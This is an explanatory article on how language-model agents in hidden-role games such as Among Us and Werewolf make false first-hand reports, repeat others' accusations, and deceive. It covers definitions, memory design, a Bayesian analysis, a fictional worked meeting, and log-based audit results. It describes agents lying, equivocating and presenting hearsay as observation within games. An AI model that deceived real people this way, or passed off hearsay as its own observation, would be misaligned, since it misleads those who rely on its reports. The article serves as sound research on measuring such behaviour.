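# Hallucinated and parroted claims in discussions between language-model agents

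## How language-model agents play and talk in hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, a minority of players with secret roles works against a majority that must identify them through discussion and voting. Examples include Werewolf (also known as Mafia), Avalon and the video game Among Us. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models play such games against one another. Each player is a language-model agent, a program that gives the model a written description of the situation, treats the model's reply as a move or as something said aloud, and repeats this until the game ends.

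These agents converse fluently but sometimes report things that never happened. A player on the majority side, who has nothing to gain under the rules from misleading the group, may describe meeting someone who was already dead. Researchers call such invented reports of experience hallucinated claims. An agent makes a parroted claim when it repeats an earlier speaker's suspicion without having observed anything to support it and without indicating that it is hearsay. Studies differ on the exact test for each kind of claim.

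### One round of the game

Among Us and similar games take place on a map. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version modelled on one of them, Goose Goose Duck. Six agents play. The engine, the program that runs the game and enforces its rules, picks one agent at random as the impostor and makes the other five crew members. Each agent learns its own role privately, and crew members know how many impostors there are but not who they are. Each crew member has five tasks to do in particular rooms of a ten-room ship. The impostor has a list of fake tasks, so it looks as busy as the others.

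Time runs in discrete steps called ticks. On each tick an agent chooses one action: wait, set off for a neighbouring room (the corridors take one to three ticks to walk), work on a task, report a body in the room, or, from one room only, call an emergency meeting. The impostor can also kill a crew member in the same room, and the body stays where it fell. Five ticks must then pass before the impostor can kill again.

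When someone finds the body and reports it, all movement stops and a meeting begins. The player who called it speaks first and the others follow in random order, for a fixed number of discussion rounds. Then each player votes to eject someone or abstains. The player with the most votes leaves the game, but nobody leaves if there is a tie or abstentions lead. The engine then removes the bodies, moves the survivors to random rooms, and starts the next round of play. Crew members win by finishing all their tasks, by ejecting the impostor, or by having someone still alive when time runs out. The impostor wins as soon as only one crew member is left alongside it, so each time the group ejects a crew member by mistake, the impostor has one fewer to kill.

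Other versions change details that affect what the players have to talk about. *AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) has 14 rooms, lets players watch other rooms through security cameras, and gives the impostors the win when time runs out. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a crew member who is busy with a task receives no observations, so it can miss a killing in the same room. Each player speaks twice per meeting, in at most 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) uses groups of four to eight players with one or more impostors, and gives the survivors three rounds of talk before each vote.

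### What an agent sees and what the engine records

Each player observes a different, small part of the game's state, which game theorists call partial observability. An agent in *QUACK* receives two pictures and a text on every tick. One picture shows the full map of the ship with the agent's own position and tasks, but no other players. The other shows the agent's current room, including any players and bodies in it and anyone just arriving or leaving. The text repeats what is visible in the room and adds details a still picture cannot show, such as the direction in which a player left.

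A crew member who spends a round in Storage therefore learns nothing directly about a killing in Medbay. It may have seen the victim walk towards Medbay some ticks earlier, and may have passed another player in a corridor room on the way. It has to infer the rest or hear it from the others, which is why the game has meetings.

The engine has no such limits and logs the full state at every tick: each agent's room, whether the agent is walking between rooms, its task progress, the impostor's remaining waiting time, and the victim, room and time of death for each body. Replaying the log for one agent yields its trajectory, the record of where it was, what it did and whom it could see at each step, including in rooms it only passed through. The engine also logs how players are randomly scattered after each meeting, since a replay could not otherwise account for a player who moves from the meeting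 to the far end of the ship.

A trajectory can confirm or refute two kinds of statement. Whether "I was in Storage" is true depends on the speaker's position. "I saw Blue in Storage" also depends on whether Blue was visible from where the speaker stood, so it can be false even if Blue was there. Yuan and colleagues use the trajectories to audit what agents say in meetings. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) relies on the same kind of check in AmongUs-X, a benchmark of more than 8,700 games on the Skeld, a spaceship map, where the simulator's record makes every alibi checkable.

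The log is for the researchers, however, and the players never read it. To tell the others where it has been, an agent must rely on its own memory, which is a piece of text.

### How a message comes about

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens before it. For a whole sequence $W$ of tokens $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_k$ this gives

$$p(W)=\prod_{j=0}^{k} p(w_j \mid w_{<j}),$$

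where $w_{<j}$ stands for everything that precedes token $j$. Producing a message means sampling one token after another from these distributions. Whatever the agent "knows" about the game has to be in the preceding text or in the model's general training.

Sarkar and colleagues use the simplest version of this arrangement. Each player's history is one long string of observations from the environment, the player's own past actions, and everything said in earlier discussions, and the model continues the string on each turn. More elaborate agents build a new prompt each time from much the same materials. In a *QUACK* meeting, the model receives the player's name, secret role and objective, the rules, a strategy guide for the role, the agent's memory of the game so far, the reason for the meeting, the speaking order, the players known to be dead, and the discussion up to that point. Agents for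 Werewolf and Avalon work similarly. In the arena of *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), each prompt combines the player's private observation, the public history and the rules, and a program parses the reply into an action such as a vote or an accusation.

The agent's own observations and the other players' words appear in the same text. In the game of Sarkar and colleagues, the environment writes lines such as "You see Player Green leaving to room 2" into a player's history, and a crew member's message in a meeting can read "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)". Only the wording and the speaker label distinguish the two. A model can use the label to tell what the agent saw from what other players told it, but nothing in the procedure requires it to do so.

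The engine also controls moves more tightly than speech. For a move, the environment lists the legal options and restricts the model's choice to them. An agent cannot walk through a wall or kill someone in another room, even if the model assigns those tokens a high probability. For a message, Sarkar and colleagues allow any printable token, and the engine passes the message to the other players unchanged. The ordinary game loop does not check a claim that begins "I saw" against the speaker's trajectory, though a designer could add that check.

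The prompts ask for details that an agent may not have. The strategy guide for crew members in *QUACK* tells early speakers to state their route, whom they met and where, and whether and when they saw the victim. It tells late speakers to work out who has a confirmed alibi and whose story contradicts the others'. It also warns against accusing without evidence and suggests abstaining when there is no strong suspect. But a crew member who remembers little of the last ten ticks is asked for a route just like one who remembers them all, and a plausible room name continues the text as smoothly as the correct one. This is a reason to expect invented reports, but it is not evidence that they arise this way.

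How much an agent can recall depends on what its designers put into the memory. In *QUACK* it is a running record of rooms occupied, players met, movements witnessed, and the transcripts and results of earlier meetings. Chi and colleagues have the model keep its own notes instead. At every step it rewrites a summary under the heading "Condensed Memory", which they express as

$$H_t^i=\phi_H(H_{t-1}^i,\,o_t,\,a_t^i).$$

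Here the new memory $H_t^i$ of agent $i$ is a summary $\phi_H$ of the old memory, the latest observation $o_t$ and the latest action $a_t^i$. The agent also sees a limited number of its most recent observations word for word. In the prompt's worked example, the observation list records that Player 1 killed Player 2, and the condensed memory correctly restates this in the first person as something the agent saw. But once the original line drops off the list, the agent has only the model's restatement and cannot recover any detail that the restatement left out or changed. The agents of Milkowski and Weninger answer in the same format, with a condensed memory, a passage of reasoning and then an action.

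In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had agents play Werewolf using GPT-3.5, which could not take in a whole game at once. Their prompt therefore contains the 15 most recent messages, older messages that simple rules select as informative (for instance because a player discloses a role), and a "reflection". For the reflection, the model chooses five questions about the game from a fixed list and makes up two more, answers each using messages retrieved by a search tool, and summarises the result. Each reflection is stored and can be used in writing later ones. An agent's guess about another player on the first day can therefore be part of what it reasons from on the third.

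Speaking order also affects what an agent can draw on. The first speaker in a meeting has only its memory, while the sixth also has five statements that are more recent in the text than most of what it observed itself. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports comparisons by Huang and Xiao in Mafia which suggest that speaking order matters. When all agents spoke simultaneously, groups identified the hidden adversaries better than silent groups did, in all nine group compositions tested, which ranged from 8 to 46 players. Taking turns removed most of that advantage. The comparisons measure how well groups find the adversaries and do not count repeated claims, so they cannot show that later speakers were parroting earlier ones.

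Sarkar and colleagues trained agents to discuss through reinforcement learning and noticed that both crew members and impostors made claims without evidence. Their main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they left open whether the problem was small models' imprecise recall or would persist in larger models. Yuan and colleagues have since found such claims in frontier models too.

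### Games with places and games of words

All of this also applies to Werewolf and Avalon, except that they have no ship. In the seven-player Werewolf of Xu and colleagues, two werewolves choose a victim each night. The other players are two plain villagers, a guard who can protect one player per night, a seer who can learn one player's role per night, and a witch with one antidote and one dose of poison. By day the survivors talk and vote someone out. Avalon has missions instead of killings. Players propose and vote on teams, and the members of a team secretly decide whether its mission succeeds. The public record of these games consists mainly of votes, deaths and mission results. Players have no locations in the game, so they cannot be mistaken about which room someone was in.

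Sarkar and colleagues call statements in Mafia unfalsifiable, whereas those in Among Us can rest on specific observations. This is nearly true for the players, but a researcher with the game engine's log can test some Mafia statements, such as a player's claim to have checked someone's role last night. Few claims can be tested this way, and plain villagers have no night action to log. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), which uses nine-player Werewolf, notes that speech is not guaranteed to be true, since players may claim a role, hide what they know or mislead the group on purpose.

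A villager therefore depends on what others say more than a crew member on a ship does. *SocialGym* (2026) measured this by playing the same 270 Werewolf deals with and without discussion. The werewolves won 73% of the games without discussion. Removing discussion also removes the reasoning that a model writes out before voting, so a further test let the models reason privately, still without discussion, and the werewolves won 69%. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, won 22% of deals with private reasoning alone and 96% with discussion, with nearly all of the gain coming from what the other players said.

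A repeated claim means different things in different games. In Werewolf, a villager who votes on an earlier speaker's word may be making the best use of the only evidence available. When a crew member in Among Us does the same, researchers can compare its vote with a separate record of what it could see for itself. Spatial games are therefore much better for studying false reports of experience, while Werewolf and Avalon are more useful for studying persuasion and how far players go along with one another.

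### From 2023 to 2026

Both kinds of game entered language-model research in 2023. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), agents running on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 searched for a key to escape a text-only house while one of them killed the others. The agents held a discussion and a vote after each murder. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 pairwise comparisons, apparently because it argued better. Within months, Xu and colleagues published agents for Werewolf, and AvalonBench did so for Avalon. In 2024, Werewolf Arena added tournaments in which models bid for the next turn to speak, and Chi and colleagues created a text version of Among Us, where they compared GPT-3.5 agents with players that acted at random. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) turned that game into a sandbox for studying deception that agents use to pursue a longer-term goal, and evaluated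 18 models. The 2026 studies are larger and work more closely from game records. Milkowski and Weninger fully logged 1,100 games played by the modest Llama 3.2, and Yuan and colleagues studied 270 played by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moved Among Us into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, where agents perceive the game as raw images and can mislead each other through movement as well as speech.

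## What counts as a hallucinated, a parroted or a dishonest claim

Suppose a crew member tells a meeting that it saw Blue in Storage, but the log shows that the two were never in the same room. Some researchers call this a hallucination regardless of why the agent said it. Others would first ask whether the agent made up the sighting to get Blue ejected, because they regard deliberate invention as ordinary play in a game of bluff. Researchers also disagree about the next speaker, who has seen nothing but says that Blue looks suspicious. Some count that as parroting, others as a normal use of testimony. The rates they publish depend heavily on how they classify such cases.

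### How researchers define hallucination

For Werewolf, Xu and colleagues limit hallucination to inconsistent information within one response and "counterfactual content in one iteration", where an iteration is everything the agent generates to produce a single message. Their examples are a plain villager who claims to have verified that Player 1 is a werewolf, which only the seer can do, and a guard who names someone to kill when the moderator asks whom to protect. In their view, a player who misstates its own role is not hallucinating, since good human players do this all the time, and neither is a player who makes up events to accuse someone falsely. They call this camouflage, their word for any action that conceals a player's identity or misleads others.

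A reader can spot both mistakes from the message and the rules, without knowing what happened in the game. Coherent inventions are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues print a game in which a plain villager opens the first day's discussion by remarking that Player 1 was very quiet during the night. The villager cannot have noticed this, because villagers have their eyes closed at night, the moderator speaks to the other roles in secret, and players are told in the prompt that they cannot perceive sound. The remark could be counterfactual content, or it could be an invented reason to suspect Player 1 (who was a werewolf), which would bring it closer to camouflage.

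In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso separate lying from deception. They define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as a statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead and gain an advantage. A player who steers the discussion towards harmless true facts therefore deceives without lying. They write that hallucination is lying without deception. Taken literally, this does not fit their definition of lying, because a model that names the wrong room by mistake does not intend to say anything incorrect. The phrase works if "lying" here means only asserting a falsehood. The scheme is useful because it treats the falsehood and the aim as separate matters.

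The most demanding requirement for deception is the aim to mislead. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1983 argument by Wimmer and colleagues that a deceiver has to represent the other person's wrong belief and make that belief a sub-goal of its own plan. An agent that misremembers a corridor needs no such plan. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. Milkowski and Weninger found that agents in their Among Us games deceived mainly through equivocation (vague or ambiguous talk) and less often through outright lies. A researcher who looks only for false statements will miss this equivocation.

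Yuan and colleagues leave the speaker's aim out of their definition. In *QUACK*, a spatial hallucination is a crew member's claim about a location or a sighting that contradicts the crew member's own trajectory. An equally false claim by the impostor counts toward the deception rate instead. A program can apply this rule without guessing at motives, but only because the speaker's role stands in for its intention. The hallucination rate covers only location and sighting claims, while the deception rate is a share of all the impostor's checkable claims, including those about tasks.

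*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), a study of the game Avalon, uses a judge model to identify hallucinations. The judge's prompt defines these as statements that contradict or fabricate game events, roles or team compositions, and includes an instruction to disregard strategy and opinion.

Mirakhor describes several failures in Among Us. Memory drift means "agents referencing rooms they never visited". Hearsay contamination means "transcript claims absorbed as first-person evidence". For example, an agent hears another player claim that Player 3 used a vent, a passage open only to impostors, and then says "I saw Player 3 vent". In parrot-heavy debate, later speakers repeat earlier accusations without advancing the evidence. Mirakhor measures hallucinations, hearsay presented as first-hand and parroting separately, each as a share of the utterances in meetings.

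These definitions require different evidence. Xu and colleagues' definition requires the message, the rules and some evidence of the player's purpose. Yuan and colleagues' requires the log and the role. Mirakhor's hearsay category requires both the log and the transcript, because it depends on what the speaker saw and what the speaker had just heard.

### Repetition and the source of a claim

Mirakhor's description of parroting does not include a rule for counting it. It leaves open how closely a later accusation has to match an earlier one, and whether "I agree with Blue, it was Red" counts even though the speaker names its source. Naming the source matters because it tells the group that there is still only one witness.

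Yuan and colleagues sort accusations by source into three groups, none of which is called parroting. An accusation is directly observed if the accuser had some first-hand basis for it, such as seeing the target or being at the scene of the killing. It is testimony-derived if the accuser had no such basis but another player had named the same target earlier in the meeting. If neither holds, it is strictly unsupported, and they count only this last group as a failure. They regard testimony-derived accusations as indirect social reasoning and report them separately. A crew member who echoes an earlier accusation therefore adds to the parroting rate in Mirakhor's benchmark, but *QUACK* does not count the echo as a failure.

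The label "testimony-derived" is also too strong, because the test checks only whether someone else named the target earlier in the meeting. It does not establish that the accuser relied on that person, and the accuser need not mention them. The test also misses testimony from outside the meeting. Agents in *QUACK* can talk to others in the same room while they move around the ship, and they remember previous meetings. If a crew member repeats a suspicion it heard in either of these ways and is the first to name the target in the current meeting, the test counts its accusation as strictly unsupported.

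Some repetition contains no claim. In the Werewolf game that Xu and colleagues print, two players in a row urge the group to keep sharing observations and add that they have no clear suspicions yet, in almost the same words. Nothing in these statements could be checked against a log. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues look for signs of trust between players, they do not count a bare statement of agreement, because it has no substantive content.

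*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) cites 1993 work by Johnson and colleagues on source-monitoring failure, in which people confuse what someone told them with what they observed. It also mentions the sleeper effect, in which information from an unreliable source can keep its influence after people have forgotten that the source was unreliable. An agent condensing its memory could similarly keep "Red came from Medbay" and drop "according to Blue".

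People can also mistake something they imagined for something they perceived. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a test of this for language models. The model works through pairs of words, where either the experimenters supply the second word or the model generates it. The model then has to identify which words the experimenters supplied and which it generated. In one version, it completes 20 or 40 pairs before the questions begin, so it has to track the sources over a longer conversation.

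When an agent falsely says "I saw" in a meeting, it may be reporting something it made up as though it had perceived it, or reporting another player's words as its own experience. The word-pair test applies only to the first confusion, since it has no other speakers whose words the model could adopt.

### Two questions to ask of a claim

Two questions sort most of these cases. Does the speaker's own history support the claim? And had another player already said it?

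| | Nobody had said it | Another player had said it |
|---|---|---|
| **Own history supports it** | First-hand report | Corroboration |
| **Own history does not support it** | Inference, hallucination or lie | Credited hearsay or parroting; also hallucination or lie, if the speaker claims to have seen it |

"Own history" here means the speaker's trajectory, which is a more lenient standard than the speaker's memory. If a speaker remembers nothing of the last ten ticks but guesses the right room, its claim still looks like a first-hand report.

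The history can also fail to support a claim, either because it contradicts the claim or because it contains no evidence either way. An agent's claim that it was in Storage is contradicted if the log shows it was in Medbay. An agent that spent the round alone, however, has seen no evidence for or against Red being the impostor. The history normally shows whether a claim about the speaker's own whereabouts is true, but it often contains no evidence about an accusation.

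Claims in the lower half of the table need further sorting by how the speaker presents them. "Blue saw Red leave Medbay, so I suspect Red" is credited hearsay. If the same speaker says only "It was Red", the claim is parroted. A speaker that draws a new conclusion from what others have said is making an inference, as long as it presents the result as a conclusion. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a crew member reports its route, says it saw no one and so cannot accuse anyone directly, and then names Bob as the most suspicious player "based on route and timing". Nobody had named Bob before, so the accusation counts as strictly unsupported. The inference may have been poor, but a good inference that named a new suspect would also count as unsupported.

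Neither question asks whether the claim is true. If Blue really did see Red kill someone, every player who repeats Blue's accusation says something true, including those who saw nothing. The trouble with a parroted claim is that it can pass for additional evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows the size of the mistake. Let $I$ be the statement that Red is the impostor, $s$ Blue's report and $r$ a later player's repetition of it. Then

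$$\frac{P(I\mid s,r)}{P(\neg I\mid s,r)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid I)}{P(s\mid \neg I)}\cdot\frac{P(r\mid s,I)}{P(r\mid s,\neg I)}.$$

If a parrot would repeat Blue's report just as readily whether Red were guilty or innocent, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. With four equally likely suspects, the odds that Red is guilty start at 1 to 3. If Blue's report is six times as likely when Red is guilty, it raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, and they stay there however many players parrot it. A listener who mistakes two repetitions for two more witnesses multiplies by six twice more and reaches 72 to 1, or nearly 99%. A repetition does carry a little information if the player has its own reason to believe Blue.

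A claim can be both parroted and hallucinated. For example, an agent that was nowhere near Medbay might hear Blue's report and say "I saw it too". Blue's report may be accurate, but the agent's claim to have seen the event is false. This is worse than ordinary parroting because the agent explicitly presents itself as a second witness.

### Why role does not reveal intent

Telling a hallucination from a lie requires knowing the speaker's intent, which neither the log nor the transcript records. The speaker's role may seem like a good substitute, because the rules give only impostors a reason to mislead.

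In Werewolf, labelling every majority-side falsehood a hallucination would misclassify some deliberate lies. Xu and colleagues describe a seer that had learned during the night that Player 1 was a werewolf. The next day it told the others that it suspected Player 1 because Player 1 had been talking actively. Xu and colleagues point out that the seer could not have heard anyone at night, so the reason was fake. But the suspicion was correct, and the invented reason let the seer pass on what it knew without revealing its role to the werewolves. Seers and witches in these games also often posed as plain villagers for their own safety.

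Crew members in *QUACK* have no secret powers to hide, and their false reports can mislead only their own side. Error is therefore the likelier explanation, and Yuan and colleagues reasonably assume it. But a crew member under suspicion has a motive to improve its alibi to avoid being ejected from the game, and one that feels sure of Red's guilt might overstate its evidence to win the vote. The log would show the same false sighting whether the crew member was mistaken or lying.

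The assumption can also fail for impostors. An impostor has the same kind of memory as the other players and can misremember a room it had no reason to conceal, but the rule in *QUACK* counts this mistake as deception. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had a language model score the players' outputs for lying, crew members almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth to gain trust. Mirakhor lists truthful impostors among the problems to fix. Without help, they confessed to killings or stayed passive when challenged.

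One remedy is to record role and truth separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) labels single statements from Among Us games with two letters. The first gives the speaker's role, D for an impostor and H for a crew member. The second gives a judge model's verdict on the truth of the public statement, given what the player knew. The judge assessed each statement twice, and the researchers kept only those that received the same verdict both times. The label DH marks an impostor statement with no falsehood in it. The collection has 1,616 of these, but 1,303 come from games in which the researchers told the impostor to say only true things or to confess. The other 313 arose without such an instruction.

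This labelling stops anyone from inferring whether a statement is true from the speaker's role, but it does not show what the speaker intended. The researchers also excluded statements that the judge found misleading but that asserted nothing false. Milkowski and Weninger found that such equivocations were the main form of deception.

Xu and colleagues tried asking the agent to explain its false claim. After a werewolf has posed as a villager, they suggest telling the agent that it is really a werewolf and asking why it claimed otherwise. They say it will probably answer that it is working with its teammate and will not reveal its identity unless it has to. They call this strong evidence that such statements are not hallucinations. The answer shows that the model can connect the false statement with the werewolf's goal. It is weaker evidence about how the statement came about, because the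 question mentions both the true role and the false one, and a model asked for a reason will usually give one.

### A worked example

The following meeting is fictional and small enough to classify by hand. Five players share a ship with four rooms, and Red is the impostor. Players see everyone in their own room and where each new arrival comes from.

| Player | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
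|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (crew) | Cafeteria | Cafeteria | Cafeteria | Medbay; reports the body |
| Green (crew) | Storage | Storage | Storage | Storage |
| Pink (crew) | Storage | Electrical | Electrical | Electrical |
| Yellow (crew) | Medbay | Medbay; dies | – | – |
| Red (impostor) | Medbay | Medbay; kills Yellow | Cafeteria | Cafeteria |

The four survivors send eight messages, two each, and some contain more than one claim. In this invented example, Green is not trying to mislead anyone, and Red names Electrical in its last message to hide that it was in Medbay. A researcher reading a real log would have to guess both agents' intentions.

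| Message | Claim | Own history | Said before? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Blue | It was in Cafeteria | Supports | No | First-hand report |
| 1, Blue | It saw Red come into Cafeteria from Medbay | Supports | No | First-hand report |
| 1, Blue | It suspects Red | Supports | No | Accusation from observation |
| 2, Green | It was in Storage the whole time | Supports | No | First-hand report |
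| 2, Green | Going by what Blue saw, it suspects Red | Silent | Yes | Credited hearsay |
| 3, Pink | It saw Green in Storage at the start | Supports | Yes | Corroboration |
| 3, Pink | It has a bad feeling about Blue | Silent | No | Accusation with no basis |
| 4, Red | It was in Cafeteria when Blue found the body | Supports | No | True but misleading |
| 5, Blue | By their own accounts Green and Pink started together, so neither killed Yellow then | Silent | No | Inference |
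| 6, Green | It saw Red come into Cafeteria too | Contradicts | Yes | Hallucinated and parroted |
| 7, Pink | It was in Electrical after the start | Supports | No | First-hand report |
| 7, Pink | The impostor is Red | Silent | Yes | Parroted, and true |
| 8, Red | It started in Electrical | Contradicts | No | Lie |

The crew members make six checkable claims about where they were or whom they saw. Five are true and one, Green's sighting in message 6, is false, so the spatial hallucination rate is one in six, or 17%. This rate excludes Red's two location claims because one of them is a lie, not a mistake like Green's. Including them would give two falsehoods in eight claims, or 25%.

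The rate per message is also one in six, because the crew members send six messages and one of them contains a hallucination. But the two rates can easily differ. If Blue had truthfully described two more sightings in its first message, the rate per claim would fall to one in eight, or 12.5%, while the rate per message would stay at 17%. Agents that make many claims per message and get most of them right have a lower hallucination rate per claim than per message.

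The crew members also make four accusations. Blue accuses Red based on observation, Green and Pink accuse Red after Blue has named it, and Pink suspects Blue without any basis. The share of ungrounded accusations depends on what counts as support. It is 25% if an earlier naming counts and 75% if only the accuser's own observation counts. If testimony counts only when the speaker credits it, the share is 50%, because Green's accusation passes and Pink's accusation of Red fails. Three of the four accusations name the real impostor, so accuracy is 75% even though only one accusation rests on anything the accuser saw.

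Each definition classifies Green's false sighting differently. Yuan and colleagues would score it as a spatial hallucination, because Green never left Storage. It fits Mirakhor's description of hearsay presented as first-hand. For Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, it is a hallucination if Green was confused and a lie if Green wanted to strengthen the case against Red. Xu and colleagues' definitions are the hardest to apply. The sighting contradicts Green's statement that it was in Storage the whole time, but Green made that statement in an earlier message, and their rule on inconsistency concerns a single response. If Green made up the sighting on purpose, it resembles the fabrications they regard as tactics, but they describe false accusations, and Red is guilty.

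Mirakhor also scores each speaker as a whole, with a measure called alibi grounding. It compares the set of rooms that agent $i$ claims with the set that it really visited:

$$A_i=\frac{|R_{\text{claim},i}\cap R_{\text{true},i}|}{|R_{\text{claim},i}\cup R_{\text{true},i}|}.$$

The score is 1 when the two sets are identical. Leaving out a room lowers it just as inventing one does, so a truthful but brief speaker can score poorly. Mirakhor describes the claimed set both as the rooms an agent says it visited and as the rooms it mentions in the discussion, and these definitions can rank agents differently. Blue visited Cafeteria and Medbay. It says only that it was in Cafeteria but mentions both rooms, so it scores ½ on claimed visits and 1 on mentions. Green visited only Storage. It says it was in Storage but also mentions Cafeteria, so it scores ½ on mentions and, if a sighting does not count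 as a claimed visit, 1 on claimed visits. Counting claimed visits therefore ranks Green, who hallucinated, above Blue, who told the truth, while counting mentions ranks Blue above Green.

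## Checking statements against the game's own log

Green's false sighting in the invented meeting was easy to catch because five players and four ticks fit in one small table. Real meetings contain far more to check. A human annotator found 223 checkable claims in 20 randomly chosen messages from Yuan and colleagues' games, about eleven per message. Checking all 270 games by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers automated the job. A language model turns each message into a list of claims, and an ordinary program then compares each claim with the engine's log. The researchers published this pipeline in May 2026 and have since revised how it treats accusations.

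### From a message to a verdict

The language model that makes the lists, called the extractor, is GPT-5.5. Its prompt contains one message, the speaker's name, the tick at which the meeting takes place, and the names of the players and rooms. It returns claims of five types:

- A location claim places a player in a room, or gives a route through several rooms in order.
- A sighting claim reports that the speaker saw another player in a room.
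- An activity claim reports that a player was working on a task, travelling or waiting.
- An accusation names a player whom the speaker suspects, with strong, moderate or weak confidence.
- A defence vouches for a player and gives the reason.

Claims about places and activities also include a description of the time, such as "at the start" or "when I found the body". The extractor is prompted to leave out vague claims and duplicates. Yuan and colleagues store the lists, so anyone who repeats the audit scores the same claims.

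The remaining steps use a program without a language model. It rebuilds every player's trajectory from the log and converts the stated time into a window of ticks. For a location claim, it checks whether the player was in that room during the window, and for a route claim, whether the player occupied the rooms in the stated order. A sighting claim holds only if the two players were visible to each other, and an activity claim only if the log contains matching task or movement events.

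Each claim then gets one of five verdicts: "true", "false", "wrong room", "near miss" or "unverifiable". "Wrong room" means the player named the right activity but the wrong place. "Near miss" means the player claimed to have been somewhere the whole time but was there only briefly. A claim is "unverifiable" if no logged event can settle it.

In one game with GPT-5.5 in every seat, a crew member told the meeting that it had seen Diana alive in Security at ticks 2 and 3, and that "I specifically saw her leave Security toward Weapons at tick 4". Diana was already dead, so the program marked the sighting false. The crew member also said that its account matched Alice's, because Alice had seen Diana alive in Weapons around tick 5. To the other players, this sounded like two witnesses whose timing matched exactly. If Alice really reported that sighting, it was false too, because nobody in this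 game comes back to life. Alice may have been the impostor or mistaken, and the crew member may have fitted its report to hers. The log cannot show how the crew member's report arose.

Only the crew members' location and sighting claims enter the spatial hallucination rate. Let $T_g$, $F_g$, $W_g$ and $M_g$ be the numbers of these claims in game $g$ with the verdicts true, false, wrong room and near miss. The rate for one game, and the average over $G$ games, are

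$$H_g=\frac{F_g+W_g}{T_g+F_g+W_g+M_g},\qquad \bar H=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}H_g.$$

The formula excludes unverifiable claims and counts near misses in the denominator but not as hallucinations. Averaging by game gives a game with two claims the same weight as a game with eighteen. If one claim is false in each, the average rate is 28%, although only 2 of the 20 claims (10%) are false.

The rate therefore covers only statements precise enough to test. The program cannot score a crew member's claim that it was near the engines for a while, so a model could lower its rate by speaking vaguely.

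Location claims raise a more awkward problem because they can be about anyone. Yuan and colleagues define a spatial hallucination as a claim that contradicts the speaker's own trajectory, but their program checks a location claim against where the player it describes actually was. If the impostor lies about having been in Electrical and a crew member later repeats the lie in good faith, the published rules would seem to count the crew member's statement as a hallucination rather than hearsay. How often this happens is unknown, but the researchers have released the game logs, so someone could recount the hallucinations using only what speakers said about their own whereabouts and sightings.

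### What the audit found

The 270 games cover nine settings. In three of them, a single model (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7) controlled all six players. In the other six, one model controlled the crew and a different one controlled the impostor, in every possible pairing. Each setting had 30 games, started from the same 30 random seeds, and all models received the same prompts.

Averaged over all games and all three models, 15.1% of the crew's checkable location and sighting claims were false. The abstract wrongly attributes this figure to the strongest agent. By crew model, the rate was 11.5% for Claude, 16.4% for GPT-5.5 and 17.3% for Gemini. The table below gives results by setting, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Yuan and colleagues obtained the intervals by resampling the 30 seeds 20,000 times.

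| Crew | Impostor | Crew wins | Spatial hallucination | Strictly unsupported accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 90.0% | 10.3% [6.9, 13.6] | 7.7% [2.5, 15.7] |
| Claude | Gemini | 63.3% | 11.7% [6.9, 17.0] | 14.9% [8.2, 22.4] |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 12.6% [9.8, 15.7] | 8.8% [4.8, 12.8] |
| Gemini | Gemini | 66.7% | 15.5% [10.6, 20.8] | 8.5% [4.7, 12.6] |
| Gemini | Claude | 76.7% | 20.8% [17.7, 24.0] | 12.2% [8.9, 15.7] |
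| Gemini | GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 15.5% [11.7, 19.2] | 15.4% [10.8, 20.8] |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 12.4% [9.0, 15.9] | 10.9% [7.3, 14.8] |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 93.3% | 19.1% [14.8, 23.6] | 16.2% [10.7, 22.2] |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini | 73.3% | 17.6% [13.5, 21.9] | 9.6% [6.4, 12.7] |

The rate at which crews make false spatial claims seems to depend on the impostor's model as well as their own. GPT-5.5 crews made false spatial claims at a rate of 12.4% when the impostor was also GPT-5.5 and 19.1% when it was Claude. Their games against Claude were the shortest of all, averaging just under 14 ticks, so longer games don't explain the higher rate.

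The games were not very long, averaging between 14 and 26 ticks with 1.0 to 1.6 meetings per game, and every prompt contained the agent's running record. An agent that named the wrong room had therefore probably misread or ignored its record. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the false reports to the difficulty of keeping track of a long game that each player sees only in part.

Impostors also made false statements, in 22.1% of their checkable claims. This figure can't be compared with the crew's 15.1% because it covers more types of claim and leaves out wrong-room verdicts. One impostor defended itself by saying that it had passed Eve alive in Security around tick 12, when Eve was already dead. Without the role label, this statement would be indistinguishable from the crew member's sighting of Diana. Near misses made up only 1.3% of the impostors' deceptive claims, which Yuan and colleagues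 take as a sign of crude lying. But only claims about how long something lasted can count as near misses, so this measure excludes most kinds of subtle lie.

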